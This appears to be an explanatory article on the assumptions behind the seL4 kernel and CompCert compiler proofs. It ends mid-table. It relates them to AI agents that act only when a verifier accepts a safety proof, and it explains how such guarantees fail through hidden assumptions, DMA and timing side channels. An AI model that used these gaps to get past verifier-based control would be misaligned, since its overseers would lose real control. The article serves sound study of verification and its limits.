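# What verified software assumes: the record of seL4 and CompCert, and what it predicts for AI agents gated by a verifier

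## What a correctness proof covers and what it takes for granted

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program does what it should. Unlike testing, which checks a program on some inputs, a proof covers every input, including those nobody thought to try. Researchers have completed such proofs for substantial pieces of working software, the best known being seL4, an operating-system kernel, and CompCert, a C compiler.

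Every correctness proof depends on assumptions that it does not prove. The processor must work, the specification of what the program should do must match what its users wanted, and usually some unproved code must be correct. How often these assumptions fail matters more now that AI systems write machine-checked proofs in bulk. It matters most for proposals to let an AI agent act only when a checker has accepted a proof that the action is safe.

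### A small example

A function that returns the larger of two whole numbers has a one-line specification, or formal statement of what it should do: given a and b, the result must be at least a, at least b, and equal to one of them. The implementation, or code, is just as short: if a > b, return a; otherwise return b. The proof has two cases. When a > b, the function returns a, which is greater than b and is one of the inputs. Otherwise, it returns b, which is at least a and is also one of the inputs. These cases cover every pair of inputs. Testing every pair of 32-bit numbers instead would take about 18 billion billion tests, or more than 580 years at a billion tests per second.

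The relation between code and specification is called refinement, which means that the specification allows every behaviour of the code. The code need not show every behaviour that the specification allows. For example, a specification that asks for the position of a largest entry in a list allows two answers when two entries tie for largest. A program that always returns the earlier position refines this specification, even though it never returns the later one.

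Correctness proofs for software of any substantial size are too long to check by eye. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports a typical length of about 600,000 lines in one recent project. Such proofs are written in a proof assistant, a program such as Isabelle/HOL, Coq (renamed Rocq in 2025) or Lean, which accepts a proof only if every step follows by the rules of its logic. A small component called the proof kernel makes the final check. Errors in the rest of the assistant can't let a false theorem through, because the kernel still has to accept the proof. For the same reason, it doesn't matter whether a person or a language model wrote the proof.

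The proved function can still return a wrong answer on a processor with a faulty comparison instruction. If the instruction treats two numbers as equal when they differ only in their last binary digit, the function returns 6 when given 7 and 6. The proof contains no mistake, but it assumes that ">" means "greater than", which is false on this processor.

The processor belongs to the trusted computing base (TCB), which is everything that must be right for the proved guarantee to hold in practice. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) calls the TCB the main threat to the validity of a verification result. The TCB usually also includes the compiler, the proof kernel and, less obviously, the specification. *SoK* (2026), a survey of verification tools for a family of cryptographic protocols, counts theorem statements as part of the TCB because the kernel can accept a proof of a misstated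 theorem that establishes nothing. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI coding agents wrote and proved. The software's TCB includes an unverified compiler, a source of random numbers outside the proofs, and a specification that an agent wrote and a human reviewed.

In *The Limits of Correctness*, Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) gives an example of a bad specification. He imagines a program for factoring a number C, specified to produce A and B such that A × B = C. The programmer completes the proof, runs the program on 14 and gets 1 and 14, because it always returns 1 and C. Amending the specification to exclude 1 isn't enough, because −1 times −14 is also 14.

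### The guarantee as a conditional

A correctness claim is therefore an "if" statement. Write A₁ to Aₙ for the assumptions:

*If A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ all hold, then every behaviour of the code is one that the specification allows.*

In symbols, (A₁ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ) ⟹ ∀B (the code can exhibit B ⟹ the specification allows B).

If the code does something the specification forbids, at least one assumption is false, so finding the cause of a bug means checking the list of assumptions. A false assumption removes the guarantee but doesn't necessarily make the program misbehave. For example, on the faulty processor above, the function still gives the right answer for 7 and 2. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, quote Gerwin Klein, one of the people behind the seL4 proof, as saying that the proof took 7,500 lines of C "out of the equation" so that reviewers could concentrate on the rest. The assumption boundary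 is the line between what a proof establishes and what it takes for granted, and the verified core is the part of the system whose behaviour the proof covers.

seL4 is a microkernel, the innermost part of an operating system, which controls what memory and which devices each program may use. By seL4's own summary, its binary code on certain ARM and RISC-V processors implements the behaviour in an abstract specification and nothing more. Further proofs cover integrity (no program changes data without permission) and confidentiality (none reads it without permission). Building the kernel took about two person-years and verifying it about twenty, according to Lim and colleagues. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what remains to be trusted, including hand-written assembly code, start-up code and the hardware.

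CompCert addresses a different weak point, the compiler. A compiler translates source code into processor instructions, and an error in it can make the compiled program violate a property proved about the source code. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* presents a C compiler with a Coq proof that the compiled program behaves as the source program prescribes, provided that the source program never performs an undefined operation.

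### Where an assumption can sit

That last proviso is a premise inside the theorem. Leroy writes the property, for a source program S and compiled code C, as

S safe ⟹ (∀B, C ⇓ B ⟹ S ⇓ B),

where "⇓ B" means "runs with observable behaviour B" and "S safe" means that no run of S does anything to which the language gives no meaning, such as reading past the end of an array. Premises are the easiest assumptions to manage. Anyone who reads the theorem sees them, and a separate proof about S can discharge this one. They can still be awkward to satisfy. seL4's theorem about information flow has the premise that device interrupts are switched off. A user who needs interrupts, and who cares only about keeping programs out of each other's memory, gets nothing from the theorem as it stands. Murray and van Oorschot think a weaker version that would serve this user may be hiding inside it, but at the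 time of their paper nobody had proved one.

Other assumptions are built into the formal model that the theorem is about. In the usual model of memory, a cell changes only when a program writes to it. In a row-hammer attack, however, rapid, repeated access to one row of a memory chip can flip bits in neighbouring rows, so the theorem remains true of the model but may not hold for the machine. Murray and van Oorschot also examined a formal model of ARM processors that other researchers had used to prove isolation between programs. The ARM manual lets certain "unknown" values vary from moment to moment, but the model gives them one fixed value, so someone could use it to prove something false of real chips. Murray and van Oorschot judged the discrepancy harmless for the isolation proofs, but finding it required a close reading of some 7,000 lines of definitions.

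Other assumptions are not written down. In November 2012 the seL4 team finished its proof that the kernel blocks unwanted flows of information between separated programs, though the proof did not cover timing. They warned in their paper that the proof might miss a channel if someone moved the kernel to a new processor with extra registers and forgot to clear them. Within a month of their writing this, Anna Lyons found such a channel on the platform they had verified. The kernel failed to clear a small piece of processor state when switching between programs, so one program could conceivably signal to another. The hardware model omitted that state because the kernel never used it, so a reviewer would have found no false statement about it.

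A proof can also depend on unwritten assumptions about how people will use the code. In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem announced a project in which an AI agent proved that existing test programs for 123 open-source libraries never crash on inputs up to a set size. Lim and colleagues built a small library to show what such a proof can miss. Its test program opens a data stream, reads from it once and closes it, and the proof succeeds. But a client that reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream makes the library read 16 bytes past the end. A reader who takes the library itself to be verified is assuming, without noticing, that clients read only once, although nobody stated this.

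### Smith, Fetzer and the replies

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large Soviet missile attack because its radar was reflecting off the risen moon. Smith used the incident to distinguish a program's relation to a model of the world from the model's relation to the world. A proof deals only with the first. It shows that two formal descriptions, the program and the specification, are compatible. Smith wanted computer scientists to call this "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". He saw no reason to think a proof would have exposed the problem at Thule, since the fault was in the program's model. Simulation would not have helped either, because it also relies on a model. He did think verification was useful, mainly because attempting it forces people to spell out the model.

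In *Program Verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer reached a harsher conclusion, that a fully reliable method for guaranteeing the performance of programs was "not even a theoretical possibility". He argued that the field relies on an ambiguity between algorithms and running programs. Deduction can settle the properties of an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a program running on a computer is part of a causal system, and only experience can show how such a system behaves.

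Ten researchers answered Fetzer in an angry letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues, 1989). They accused him of attacking a straw man, since no one in the field promised an absolute guarantee, and of ignoring a large body of work on verifying compilers, operating systems and hardware. Fetzer replied that these too are physical things, so absolute verification, which is conclusive, does not apply to them. Relative verification does apply, he wrote, but it is not conclusive.

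The view Fetzer attacked was only partly a straw man. His main target, the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare, had written of "confidence limited only by the reliability of the electronics" (quoted in the University at Buffalo's *Can Programs Be Verified?*), which allows for faulty hardware but not for a bad specification. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, holds that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who thinks verification makes testing unnecessary. McCarthy (1989) came close to that view in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, a draft reply to Fetzer, where he gave the goal of verification as eliminating the testing of programs on cases. But he also listed the machine, its manual, the compiler, the proof checker and the specification as things that may still be wrong.

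Other critics addressed Fetzer's argument itself. William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young conceded that a physical logic gate does not always behave like its mathematical counterpart, but they thought the difference small enough to ignore and added that refusing to connect the two would also rule out physical science. Barwise (1989), who reports this exchange in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, agreed with Fetzer that mathematical certainty applies only to the model. But that is normal in applied mathematics, and engineers get along with it. Hähnle (2022), in *Program and Code*, uses "program" for the mathematical object and "code" for what runs on the machine, and argues that Fetzer was wrong to conclude that programs cannot be verified because code cannot be. Hähnle points out that even a procedure that adds one to a number needs a choice of model. With ordinary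 integers the result is always larger than the input, but with 32-bit integers, adding one to 2,147,483,647 gives −2,147,483,648.

The better replies accept Fetzer's premise and reject his pessimism. The two sides disagree about how wide the gap between model and machine is in practice, and philosophy can't settle that. Barwise expected the answer to vary. He thought models of computers were good by the standards of applied mathematics, while models of a system's surroundings and users were far worse. McCarthy made a related distinction with a program that directs aircraft landing at an airport. One specification relates the program's outputs to its inputs, for example by requiring that it clear an aircraft to land only after receiving word that the previous one has left the runway. Another requires that the aircraft land safely. The program's text and the rules of its language are enough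 to prove the first, but proving the second also requires a theory of sensors, radios, pilots and aeroplanes.

In a verifier-gated agent, an untrusted part, typically a learned model, proposes actions, and a trusted checker permits only those that come with an accepted proof of safety. This division of labour is old. In proof-carrying code, as Leroy describes it, the producer of a program supplies a proof with it, and the user has to trust only the checker. That proof is about the code, but an agent's actions have effects outside the computer, so its proofs require a world model, a formal description of the environment. The guarantees also depend on the software around the checker. *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026) presents a set of machine-checked rules for AI systems, whose guarantees lapse if the running system departs from the formal model.

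### What the record can show

Paulson thinks the evidence so far suggests that people do not find bugs in verified code, a claim that can be checked against the record. He reports that seL4's developers still test the code that the proof assumes is correct and the configurations it does not cover. They also test the verified code to confirm that its interface is the one they intended.

Random testing feeds a system large numbers of machine-generated inputs and looks for wrong results. It runs the real executable on a real processor, so it tests the assumptions along with the verified core, and an investigator can often tell which of the two caused a failure. A clean result is weaker evidence because, as Murray and van Oorschot note, it gives assurance only if the software in use never reaches a state that the tests missed. Audits, in which people read the unproved code and the specification,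 can find faults that no test has triggered, but the number found depends on who looked and how hard. Each report of an error in code that its makers called verified shows a way that a true theorem can mislead, or that the word "verified" can be applied to more than the theorem covers, but these reports can't establish how often such errors occur.

Years of service provide the fullest test of how well the program, the model and the world fit together, and Smith observed that people usually accept software because of such experience, not because of proof. A lack of reported failures is strong evidence if many copies ran under hostile conditions and somebody was watching for failures, but weak evidence if only a few copies ran in sheltered use. All of this evidence comes from fixed programs such as kernels and compilers, so applying it to an agent that searches for actions it can prove safe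 requires a further argument.

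## What the seL4 proofs state and assume

An operating-system kernel runs in the processor's privileged mode, where code can reach all memory and every device, so a kernel bug can damage anything else on the machine. A microkernel lowers this risk by keeping as little code as possible in that mode. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code, while the seL4 microkernel has 10,000 to 12,000 (Heiser, 2026, *seL4*). It provides threads, address spaces, a way for one program to call another, simple signals, limits on processor time and interrupt delivery. File systems, network software and device drivers run outside the kernel as ordinary programs, and the kernel keeps them apart.

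seL4 controls access with capabilities. A capability is an entry in a kernel table that names an object, such as a page of memory, and the rights that its holder has over that object. Programs can use the capabilities they hold and pass them on, but they can't forge new ones, because they have no way to write to the kernel's tables. Everything that seL4 promises about security depends on the contents of these tables.

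### From security policy to machine code

The proofs connect several descriptions of the same kernel. The central one is the abstract specification, which gives the effect of every system call (a request from a program to the kernel) without fixing how the kernel achieves it. For scheduling, it lets the kernel run any thread that is ready, or sit idle. An executable specification, one level down, fixes the method, which is to search the priority queues from the highest priority and take the first ready thread. The C code does the same with pointers and packed bits. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, treat each description as a machine that moves from state to state. Writing A for the abstract specification, E for the executable one and C for the code, they proved that

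*E refines A, and C refines E,*

from which it follows that C refines A. The team finished on 29 July 2009, when, as seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* recounts, they removed the last "sorry", the word that marks an unproved claim in Isabelle.

The proofs work by simulation. The team chose a relation R between the states of the lower machine and those of the upper one, and showed for every step s → s′ of the lower machine that

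R(s, σ) ∧ s → s′ ⟹ ∃σ′ (σ → σ′ ∧ R(s′, σ′)).

In words, if the two machines are in matching states and the lower one takes a step, the upper one can take a step that makes them match again. If they also match at the start, every run of the C code has a matching run of the specification. The model lets programs outside the kernel change the memory they can reach in any way, so the theorem covers malicious programs as well as buggy ones. It also implies that every system call returns and that the kernel never follows a null pointer.

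Klein and colleagues conceded that such a theorem shows only that the code has the same bugs as the specification, but noted that the specification is a third of the size of the C code and easier to reason about. The team later gave a stronger answer to this objection by proving security properties of the specification itself. One of these is integrity, which means that no program changes data without permission. Integrity also holds for the code, because refinement ensures that the specification allows every run of the code.

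Confidentiality is harder to prove because it concerns pairs of runs. The theorem is that if two runs of the system differ only in the secrets held by one group of programs, another group without permission to learn those secrets observes the same thing in both. Refinement alone does not preserve this property. If the specification lets the kernel run any ready thread, it also allows code that picks the thread according to a secret, and another program could then learn the secret by watching which thread runs. The team had to remove such open choices from the specification before proving confidentiality.

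The theorem also depends on how people set up the system. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* explains that it protects scheduling domains, groups of programs that take turns on the processor, and not individual threads within a domain. Until June 2026, developers had to fix the timetable of these turns when they compiled the kernel. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by leaders of the seL4 verification, has since proved a version that can load a new timetable while the system runs. To help with the rest of the set-up, the project offers a language for describing which program should hold which capabilities, and an initialiser that creates exactly that arrangement. The proof that the initialiser does this correctly covers one configuration.

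### Which configurations have which proofs

Each seL4 proof applies to a verified configuration, which is a particular combination of processor, platform and build options. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with later announcements by Proofcraft.

| Configuration | C code refines specification | Integrity | Confidentiality | Binary matches C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
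| 32-bit ARM, i.MX 6 board | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 32-bit ARM, i.MX 8M Mini board | yes | no | no | no |
| 32-bit ARM, hypervisor mode | yes | no | no | no |
| 64-bit ARM | yes | yes | yes, August 2026 | no |
| 64-bit RISC-V | yes | yes | yes | yes, 2021 |
| 64-bit RISC-V, mixed-criticality | yes, June 2026 | no | no | no |
| 32-bit ARM, mixed-criticality | in progress | no | no | no |
| 64-bit x86 | yes | no | no | no |

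Mixed-criticality configurations let urgent and less urgent tasks share a processor under strict time budgets, which car makers in particular want. The configurations page omits the RISC-V binary proof, but Heiser announced it in *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (2021). Trustworthy Systems, the research group that created seL4 and is now at UNSW Sydney, also lists it as completed in *The seL4 verification project*.

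Only the i.MX 6 configuration has proofs for every link, including the initialiser. On 64-bit ARM, the security theorems reach the C code, but the compiler must still be trusted. Even a "yes" in the first column can leave out part of the kernel, such as the fast path on x86, a hand-optimised route for the most common messages. In every configuration, the proofs cover only a single processor core, so a developer who switches on a second core is running unproved code. The proofs also exclude start-up, debugging interfaces and the hardware that restricts devices' access to memory.

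### How the compiler left the trusted base

In 2009 the team assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code, the management of caches and the hardware were all correct. By 2014, when Klein, Andronick and colleagues published *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, the team no longer had to assume that the compiler and linker were correct for the ARM configuration it had verified. It had also verified the fast path, which was outside the verified code in 2009, and its proofs of integrity and confidentiality had narrowed the gap between the specification and what users want. The proofs grew from 200,000 lines to 480,000 by 2014, and Heiser puts them at well over a million in 2026. They still assume that the assembly code, the start-up code, the management of caches and the hardware are correct.

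The largest change was removing the compiler from the proof's assumptions. seL4 is compiled with GCC, which has hundreds of thousands of lines of code and no proof of correctness. In 2013 Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Gerwin Klein removed the need to trust it by using translation validation, which checks a translator's output after each run instead of proving the translator correct. Their method takes the meaning of the C code from the existing Isabelle proof. It uses a second proof assistant, HOL4, to derive what the compiled machine code does from a formal model of ARM instructions developed at Cambridge. The tools then express both as graphs of simple steps and try to prove, function by function, that the machine code does only what the C code allows. Loops require proof by induction because the tools can't check every possible number of repetitions separately.

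The tool does most of this checking with SMT solvers, programs that search for values that make a formula true or report that none exist. Suppose the C code divides a signed number x by 2, and the compiler has replaced the division with an instruction that shifts the binary digits of x one place to the right. The tool uses a solver to look for an x for which the two results differ. The solver can return −1, since C rounds −1/2 to 0 while the shift gives −1, so the replacement is wrong and the check fails. If the compiler had added the usual correction for negative numbers, the solver would have found no such x, and the tool would have moved on to the next claim.

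This added new software to the trusted base. The project uses two solvers, Z3 and SONOLAR, which according to seL4's list of assumptions offer less assurance than Isabelle/HOL and HOL4, because no small proof kernel checks their answers. For this reason Klein and colleagues wrote in 2014 that the result was not, strictly speaking, an end-to-end theorem in Isabelle/HOL. The method was still worthwhile, because a compiler error gets through only if GCC produces wrong code and a solver is wrong about that same code, which is much less likely than either mistake alone. The method also works only when the tools can recognise what the compiler did. An earlier list of assumptions from Trustworthy Systems restricted the result to moderate optimisation levels, and the current one requires particular compiler settings.

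The main problem with using CompCert, a compiler that already has a proof, is that its theorem and seL4's rely on different definitions of C. CompCert's theorem starts from a definition written in Coq, and seL4's ends at one written in Isabelle/HOL. Joining the two theorems would require a proof that both definitions give the kernel's code the same meaning. Heiser calls this a real problem for any compiler, because the C language is ambiguous. The seL4 developers also got slower code when they tried CompCert years ago.

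The definitions of C differ, most importantly in how they treat memory. An ordinary C program gets new memory from the standard library. A kernel has no library beneath it, so seL4 takes a stretch of raw memory and starts using it as, for example, a thread record. The C standard, read strictly, leaves some of the operations this involves undefined. seL4's definition allows them and fixes other details to match GCC's behavior. But Leroy's theorem about CompCert assumes that the source program never does anything undefined. The seL4 developers doubt that they could prove this for the kernel, although they expect that CompCert would compile it as they intend. Translation validation avoids the mismatch by checking the binary against the definition of C used in the rest of the seL4 proof.

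More recently, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, used AI agents to prove security properties of the Signal messaging protocol's reference implementation directly from its 64-bit ARM machine code rather than its source code. Lean's proof kernel checked all of the roughly 6.5 million lines of proof, so the result doesn't depend on trusting a solver. The parts that must still be trusted include about 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions of ARM instructions.

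### The published assumptions

The project's list begins with assembly code, about 340 lines on ARM and a similar amount on other processors. C can't express some operations, such as saving a program's registers when it enters the kernel and restoring them when it leaves. If this code restored the wrong value, a program would resume with a corrupted register or with another program's data, which would violate integrity or confidentiality. It would also break functional correctness in practice, because the refinement theorem describes what happens between entry and exit and assumes that both work correctly. *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (seL4 Foundation, 2026) lists one such error, which let one program's register value overwrite another's on verified ARM configurations. The binary proof doesn't cover this code, because it compares machine code with C and this code has no C source.

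Every theorem assumes that the processor behaves as the formal model predicts, that nobody has tampered with it and that it runs within its operating conditions. Formal models of the ARM and RISC-V instruction sets have made this hardware assumption more precise, and the binary proof connects to them. But as Heiser notes, nothing guarantees that a given chip follows its instruction set.

Programs use virtual addresses, which the processor's memory management unit translates into physical ones using page tables. Because these lookups are slow, the processor keeps recent translations in a small store called the translation lookaside buffer, or TLB. Suppose the kernel takes a page of memory away from program P and gives it to program Q. If the kernel changes P's page table but doesn't clear the old entry from the TLB, P can still read and write the page. Integrity and confidentiality then both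 fail on the real machine, even though P has lost access in the specification.

The proof represents the instructions that clear these stores only as named operations, such as "invalidate TLB". The team assumed very little about these operations, mainly that they don't change the kernel's memory. This assumption is easy to check, but it also means the proof can't detect a missing or misplaced call. In 2009 the team relied on ordinary testing for these operations, and Trustworthy Systems still describes a formal treatment of the TLB as under investigation. The assumption that the operations are harmless has also failed. The seL4 Foundation's July 2026 release fixed a cache operation that could crash some verified kernels.

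The proof assumes that about 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct. The simulation argument shows that if the kernel's state matches the specification's before a step, it will match afterwards, but the start-up code has to make them match in the first place. It also has to establish more than 150 invariants, facts that the proof shows every kernel operation preserves. One is that kernel objects never overlap in memory. If the start-up code made two objects overlap, the proof that later operations keep objects apart would not apply, and none of the theorems would be guaranteed to hold for that system. The team once proved an earlier version of this code correct down to the level of an executable specification. The proof about the initialiser doesn't cover the start-up code, because the initialiser is an ordinary program that runs after the kernel has started.

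The seL4 project lists virtual memory among its assumptions but hesitates to call it one. The use of page tables to separate programs is fully verified, but the kernel's own reads and writes also go through page tables. If a table were wrong, the kernel could write to one variable and change another. The model of C rules this out by treating kernel memory as one flat array. To justify the model, seL4 keeps its own memory at a fixed position in every address space, and the team proved that this arrangement always holds, along with other conditions they thought necessary. The model did not require them to find every condition, so, as the project puts it, "you have to trust us that we got all necessary conditions". A missing one would undermine functional correctness, and the security theorems with it. Klein and colleagues showed in 2009 that kernel memory access can be modelled from first principles,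 so closing this gap is a matter of effort.

The project separately lists two assumptions of a more philosophical kind, that higher-order logic is consistent and that Isabelle checked the proof correctly. It advises anyone worried about the proof to worry about the other assumptions instead. The two remaining assumptions, about devices and side channels, show most clearly how a system can fail while all the proved code works.

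### A network card and a physical address

A network card moves a lot of data, so it writes incoming packets straight into memory without involving the processor. This is called direct memory access, or DMA. In seL4, the card's driver is an ordinary program outside the kernel, with a capability for the page of addresses it uses to control the card. Suppose the kernel keeps a table of capabilities at physical address 0x80004000, and the driver's buffer is at 0x90000000.

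1. The driver should write 0x90000000 into the card's "put the next packet here" register. Through a bug or malice, it writes 0x80004000.
2. The memory management unit checks whether the driver may write to that register. It may, so the write goes ahead. The unit checks where a program writes and ignores the value, which to the processor is only a number.
3. A packet arrives, and the card copies it to physical address 0x80004000. No processor instruction performs this copy, so the memory management unit doesn't check it and no kernel code runs.
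4. The kernel's table now contains bytes chosen by whoever sent the packet. If those bytes have the form of a capability for all of memory, some program now holds that capability.
5. The program makes a system call. The kernel looks up the capability and, exactly as specified, grants the request.

The verified code has made no mistake in any of these steps, but it started step 5 from a state that the proof rules out. The proof rules out that state because the model has steps for the kernel, programs and an idle processor, but none in which a device changes the kernel's memory. Functional correctness, integrity and confidentiality all fail. A card can also break confidentiality without changing memory. If the driver gives it the address of another program's data as a packet to send, the card will send that data over the network.

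In December 2015 a user on seL4's mailing list asked how the kernel prevents harmful DMA, giving the example of a disk controller that could write the contents of a disk all over memory. Gerwin Klein replied that it doesn't, and that in general it can't. The proofs assume that no harmful DMA occurs, and whoever builds a system has to check that assumption. They can deny all programs access to DMA devices, which is sometimes enough for a simple system, or they can trust both the devices and their drivers. The project's list of assumptions is stricter about drivers, requiring a formal proof for any driver of a DMA device if the kernel's guarantees are to still hold.

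Many machines also have an IOMMU, which checks the memory addresses that devices use, as the memory management unit does for programs. Klein wrote that with an IOMMU, seL4 is in control. In the example, the IOMMU would block the copy in step 3. But no verified configuration takes the IOMMU into account, so the kernel code that sets it up has no proof. With an IOMMU, users therefore have to trust one piece of hardware and a small amount of unproved kernel code instead of every driver. This is a large practical improvement, although the proofs still don't cover DMA.

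### Spectre and the missing channel

The last assumption, which applies only to confidentiality, is that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can flow. The project itself says, "We know this not to be the case." The proof covers channels that work by storing data somewhere in the kernel, but not timing channels.

*Where are we with Time Protection* (Sison, 2026) illustrates the usual timing channel with two programs that share a cache, a small fast memory that holds recently used data. A spy program fills part of the cache with its own data and waits. If the other program then uses memory that maps to the same part, it pushes the spy's data out. When the spy reads its data again, the slow read reveals which part of memory the other program used, even though neither program has read anything without permission.

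In January 2018 researchers disclosed two attacks, Spectre and Meltdown, that use this kind of channel to extract data. Processors save time by predicting the outcome of a check and continuing before the check is complete. In one form of Spectre, the program under attack checks whether i is within the bounds of an array A and, if it is, reads A[i] and uses the result to choose a line of a second array B to read. An attacker first supplies valid values of i, which train the processor to predict that the check will succeed. The attacker then supplies an i that points past the end of A, to a secret byte with the value 83. The processor wrongly predicts success, reads the secret and fetches line 83 of B. When the check fails, the processor discards the results, but line 83 stays in the cache. An attacker who can read B then times an access to each of its lines and learns that the secret is 83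 because that line loads fast. Meltdown let programs on many Intel processors read kernel memory in a similar way, before the processor had enforced the ban on reading it.

The wrong guess leaves no trace in a model of registers and memory, because the processor restores everything the model contains. seL4's confidentiality theorem therefore remained true, but it never guaranteed protection against Spectre. Functional correctness and integrity were unaffected, since neither Spectre nor Meltdown changes any data. seL4 has no confidentiality theorem for x86, so Meltdown did not contradict one there.

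Some of the seL4 researchers had already published measurements of timing channels on seL4 in 2014, before Spectre. At that time it was natural to think of the sender as a malicious program that had obtained a secret, or as careless code whose memory accesses depended on one. Trustworthy Systems' *Time Protection* draws the lesson from Spectre that an attacker can make even trustworthy code leak. So a broad assumption, which the project had openly called false, covered an attack that the project had not foreseen. But users could not judge from the assumption how much a program could learn or how easily, and the risk turned out to be much worse than it had seemed.

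### Time protection

The group's response is a set of kernel mechanisms called time protection, which Qian Ge, Yuval Yarom, Tom Chothia and Heiser implemented in seL4 in 2019. Time protection is meant to prevent anything one domain does from affecting how fast another runs. The kernel divides large caches by giving each domain only pages of memory that map to its own part of the cache. It can't divide the small caches and prediction tables inside a processor core, so it clears them whenever it switches domains. Clearing takes longer if the outgoing domain has used the cache heavily, and that delay would itself leak information, so the kernel waits until a fixed time has passed before starting the next domain. Each domain also gets its own copy of the kernel, because otherwise two domains could signal to each other through shared kernel code.

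These mechanisms need processors that can clear all the relevant state, and current ones can't, as Heiser, Murray and Klein (2020) acknowledge. Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues tested the defences against five known channels on an open-source RISC-V processor in *Prevention of Microarchitectural Covert Channels on an Open-Source 64-bit RISC-V Core* (2020). Without hardware support, the defences had high overhead and were incomplete. Adding a single instruction that clears the processor's internal state closed all five channels. They developed this instruction, called fence.t, further in *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* (2022), so that the time needed to switch no longer depends on what ran before. A RISC-V working group is considering it for the standard instruction set.

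Sharing data between domains without leaks is still difficult. If one domain may send data to another through shared memory but nothing may flow back, the receiver can still leak information to the sender. Its reads can push data out of the cache, which the sender can detect by timing its own accesses. Sison reports that Varun Sethu compared several remedies on seL4 in 2025. Copying the data between separate buffers removed the leak but added roughly 19% to 34% overhead per page. Reserving part of the cache for shared memory wastes space, and clearing the reserved part did not stop the leak when the shared buffer was large.

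Nobody has yet proved that time protection works in seL4. The planned proof tracks which addresses the kernel touches instead of reasoning about time directly. This is enough because the kernel can't disturb another domain's part of the cache if, while serving one domain, it touches only addresses in that domain's part of memory. Liang (2025), in *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection*, asks how to prove that if one program stays within its partition, another that behaves the same way does too. Ordinary refinement can't prove this, because two programs can produce the same results while touching different addresses. For example, the abstract specification records which capability came from which as a tree, while the C code uses a linked list. Removing an entry from the list means writing to its neighbours, and those writes don't appear in the specification.

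The researchers first tried to record every touched address in the abstract specification. By Sison's count, this caused more than 685 breakages in existing proofs, even after the team had repaired some, and an unknown number more were expected at lower levels. They then switched to proving that the kernel's references never point outside a fixed set of addresses, and using that to show that the C code stays within the set. The work stopped when its Australian grant ran out and resumed in 2025 with German funding. In September 2026 the team was still working on the first part of the proof, which covers the abstract specification. A finished theorem would still assume that fence.t clears everything it should. PlanV, a company in Munich, plans to verify the circuit that implements fence.t.

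## What the CompCert proof states and assumes

The seL4 team removed the need to trust GCC by checking the binary it produced. CompCert's developers proved the compiler itself correct, so their result applies to every program it accepts. CompCert translates C into assembly code for ARM, PowerPC, RISC-V and x86 processors. Users lose little speed with CompCert. According to its manual, the code it generates for 64-bit ARM performs about 90% as well as code from GCC at its first optimisation level.

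### The theorem and its conditions

For a source program S and compiled code C, the theorem is:

*If the compiler turns S into C without reporting an error, and no run of S does anything undefined, then every observable behaviour of C is one that S allows.*

In symbols, the theorem adds the premise Comp(S) = OK(C), where Comp is the compiler, to the formula given earlier.

The first condition lets the compiler refuse a program. Leroy points out that a compiler would satisfy the theorem even if it rejected every program, so users have to test whether CompCert accepts their code. In return, any part of the compiler can stop with an error when a check fails, and the theorem still holds.

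The second condition is needed because a compiler can't preserve a meaning that the source program doesn't have. In CompCert's definition of C, memory consists of separate blocks, and a write past the end of an array has no defined result. On a real processor, the write changes whatever lies next in memory, which depends on how the compiler arranged the data. A milder case is a program that divides by zero and never uses the answer. The compiler may delete the division, and the compiled program then runs without the source program's fault.

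As in seL4, the conclusion is refinement, meaning that the compiled program behaves only in ways the source program allows. It need not show all of those behaviors, because C leaves some choices to the compiler. In the expression f() + g(), for example, the compiler may call either function first. If f prints "f" and g prints "g", the source program allows both "fg" and "gf", but the compiled program may always print the same one.

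"Observable" behavior covers input and output, accesses to volatile variables (those that hardware may read or change, such as device registers), and whether and how the program ends. It doesn't include running time or memory use, so a proof that a source program meets a deadline doesn't apply to the compiled code. The theorem also doesn't rule out the compiled program running out of stack space, because memory in the model is infinite.

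The theorem as stated guarantees nothing about a program that can do something undefined. The Coq development also contains a slightly stronger version, which appears in Certicompil's *Module Complements*, part of a research variant of CompCert. It says that each behaviour of the compiled code either equals a behaviour of the source or agrees with one up to the point where the source does something undefined. If a program prints "ready" and then reads past the end of an array, the compiled program must still print "ready", but after that it may do anything. Runs that never reach the faulty read keep the full guarantee, but this helps little against attackers, who choose inputs that do reach it. A user who wants a guarantee about the executable must therefore first show that the source is free of undefined behaviour.

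If every run of the source program satisfies a specification that excludes undefined behaviour, then every run of the compiled code satisfies it too. A proof that the source meets such a specification therefore also applies to the compiled code.

CompCert's proof uses simulation, like seL4's, but mostly in the opposite direction. The developers show that the compiled code C can match each step of the source program S, so "every behaviour of S is a behaviour of C". Leroy chose this direction because the argument can follow the source program's execution. The developers want the converse, that every behaviour of C is a behaviour of S. To derive it, suppose that C has behaviour B. S has some behaviour B′, and since S is safe, C can show B′ as well. But compiled code is deterministic, so with the same inputs it has only one behaviour. Hence B = B′, and S allows B.

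### One file's route through the compiler

The table shows how an example file goes from text to executable. The file includes a header, defines a constant LIMIT as a macro, and contains a function that copies a small structure.

| Stage | What happens to the file | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | An external program pastes in the header and replaces LIMIT with its value | trusted |
| Pre-parsing | OCaml code splits the text into words and marks the names of types | trusted |
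| Parsing | The parser builds a syntax tree | proved against a formal grammar |
| Elaboration | OCaml code adds types, renames variables and simplifies the tree | trusted |
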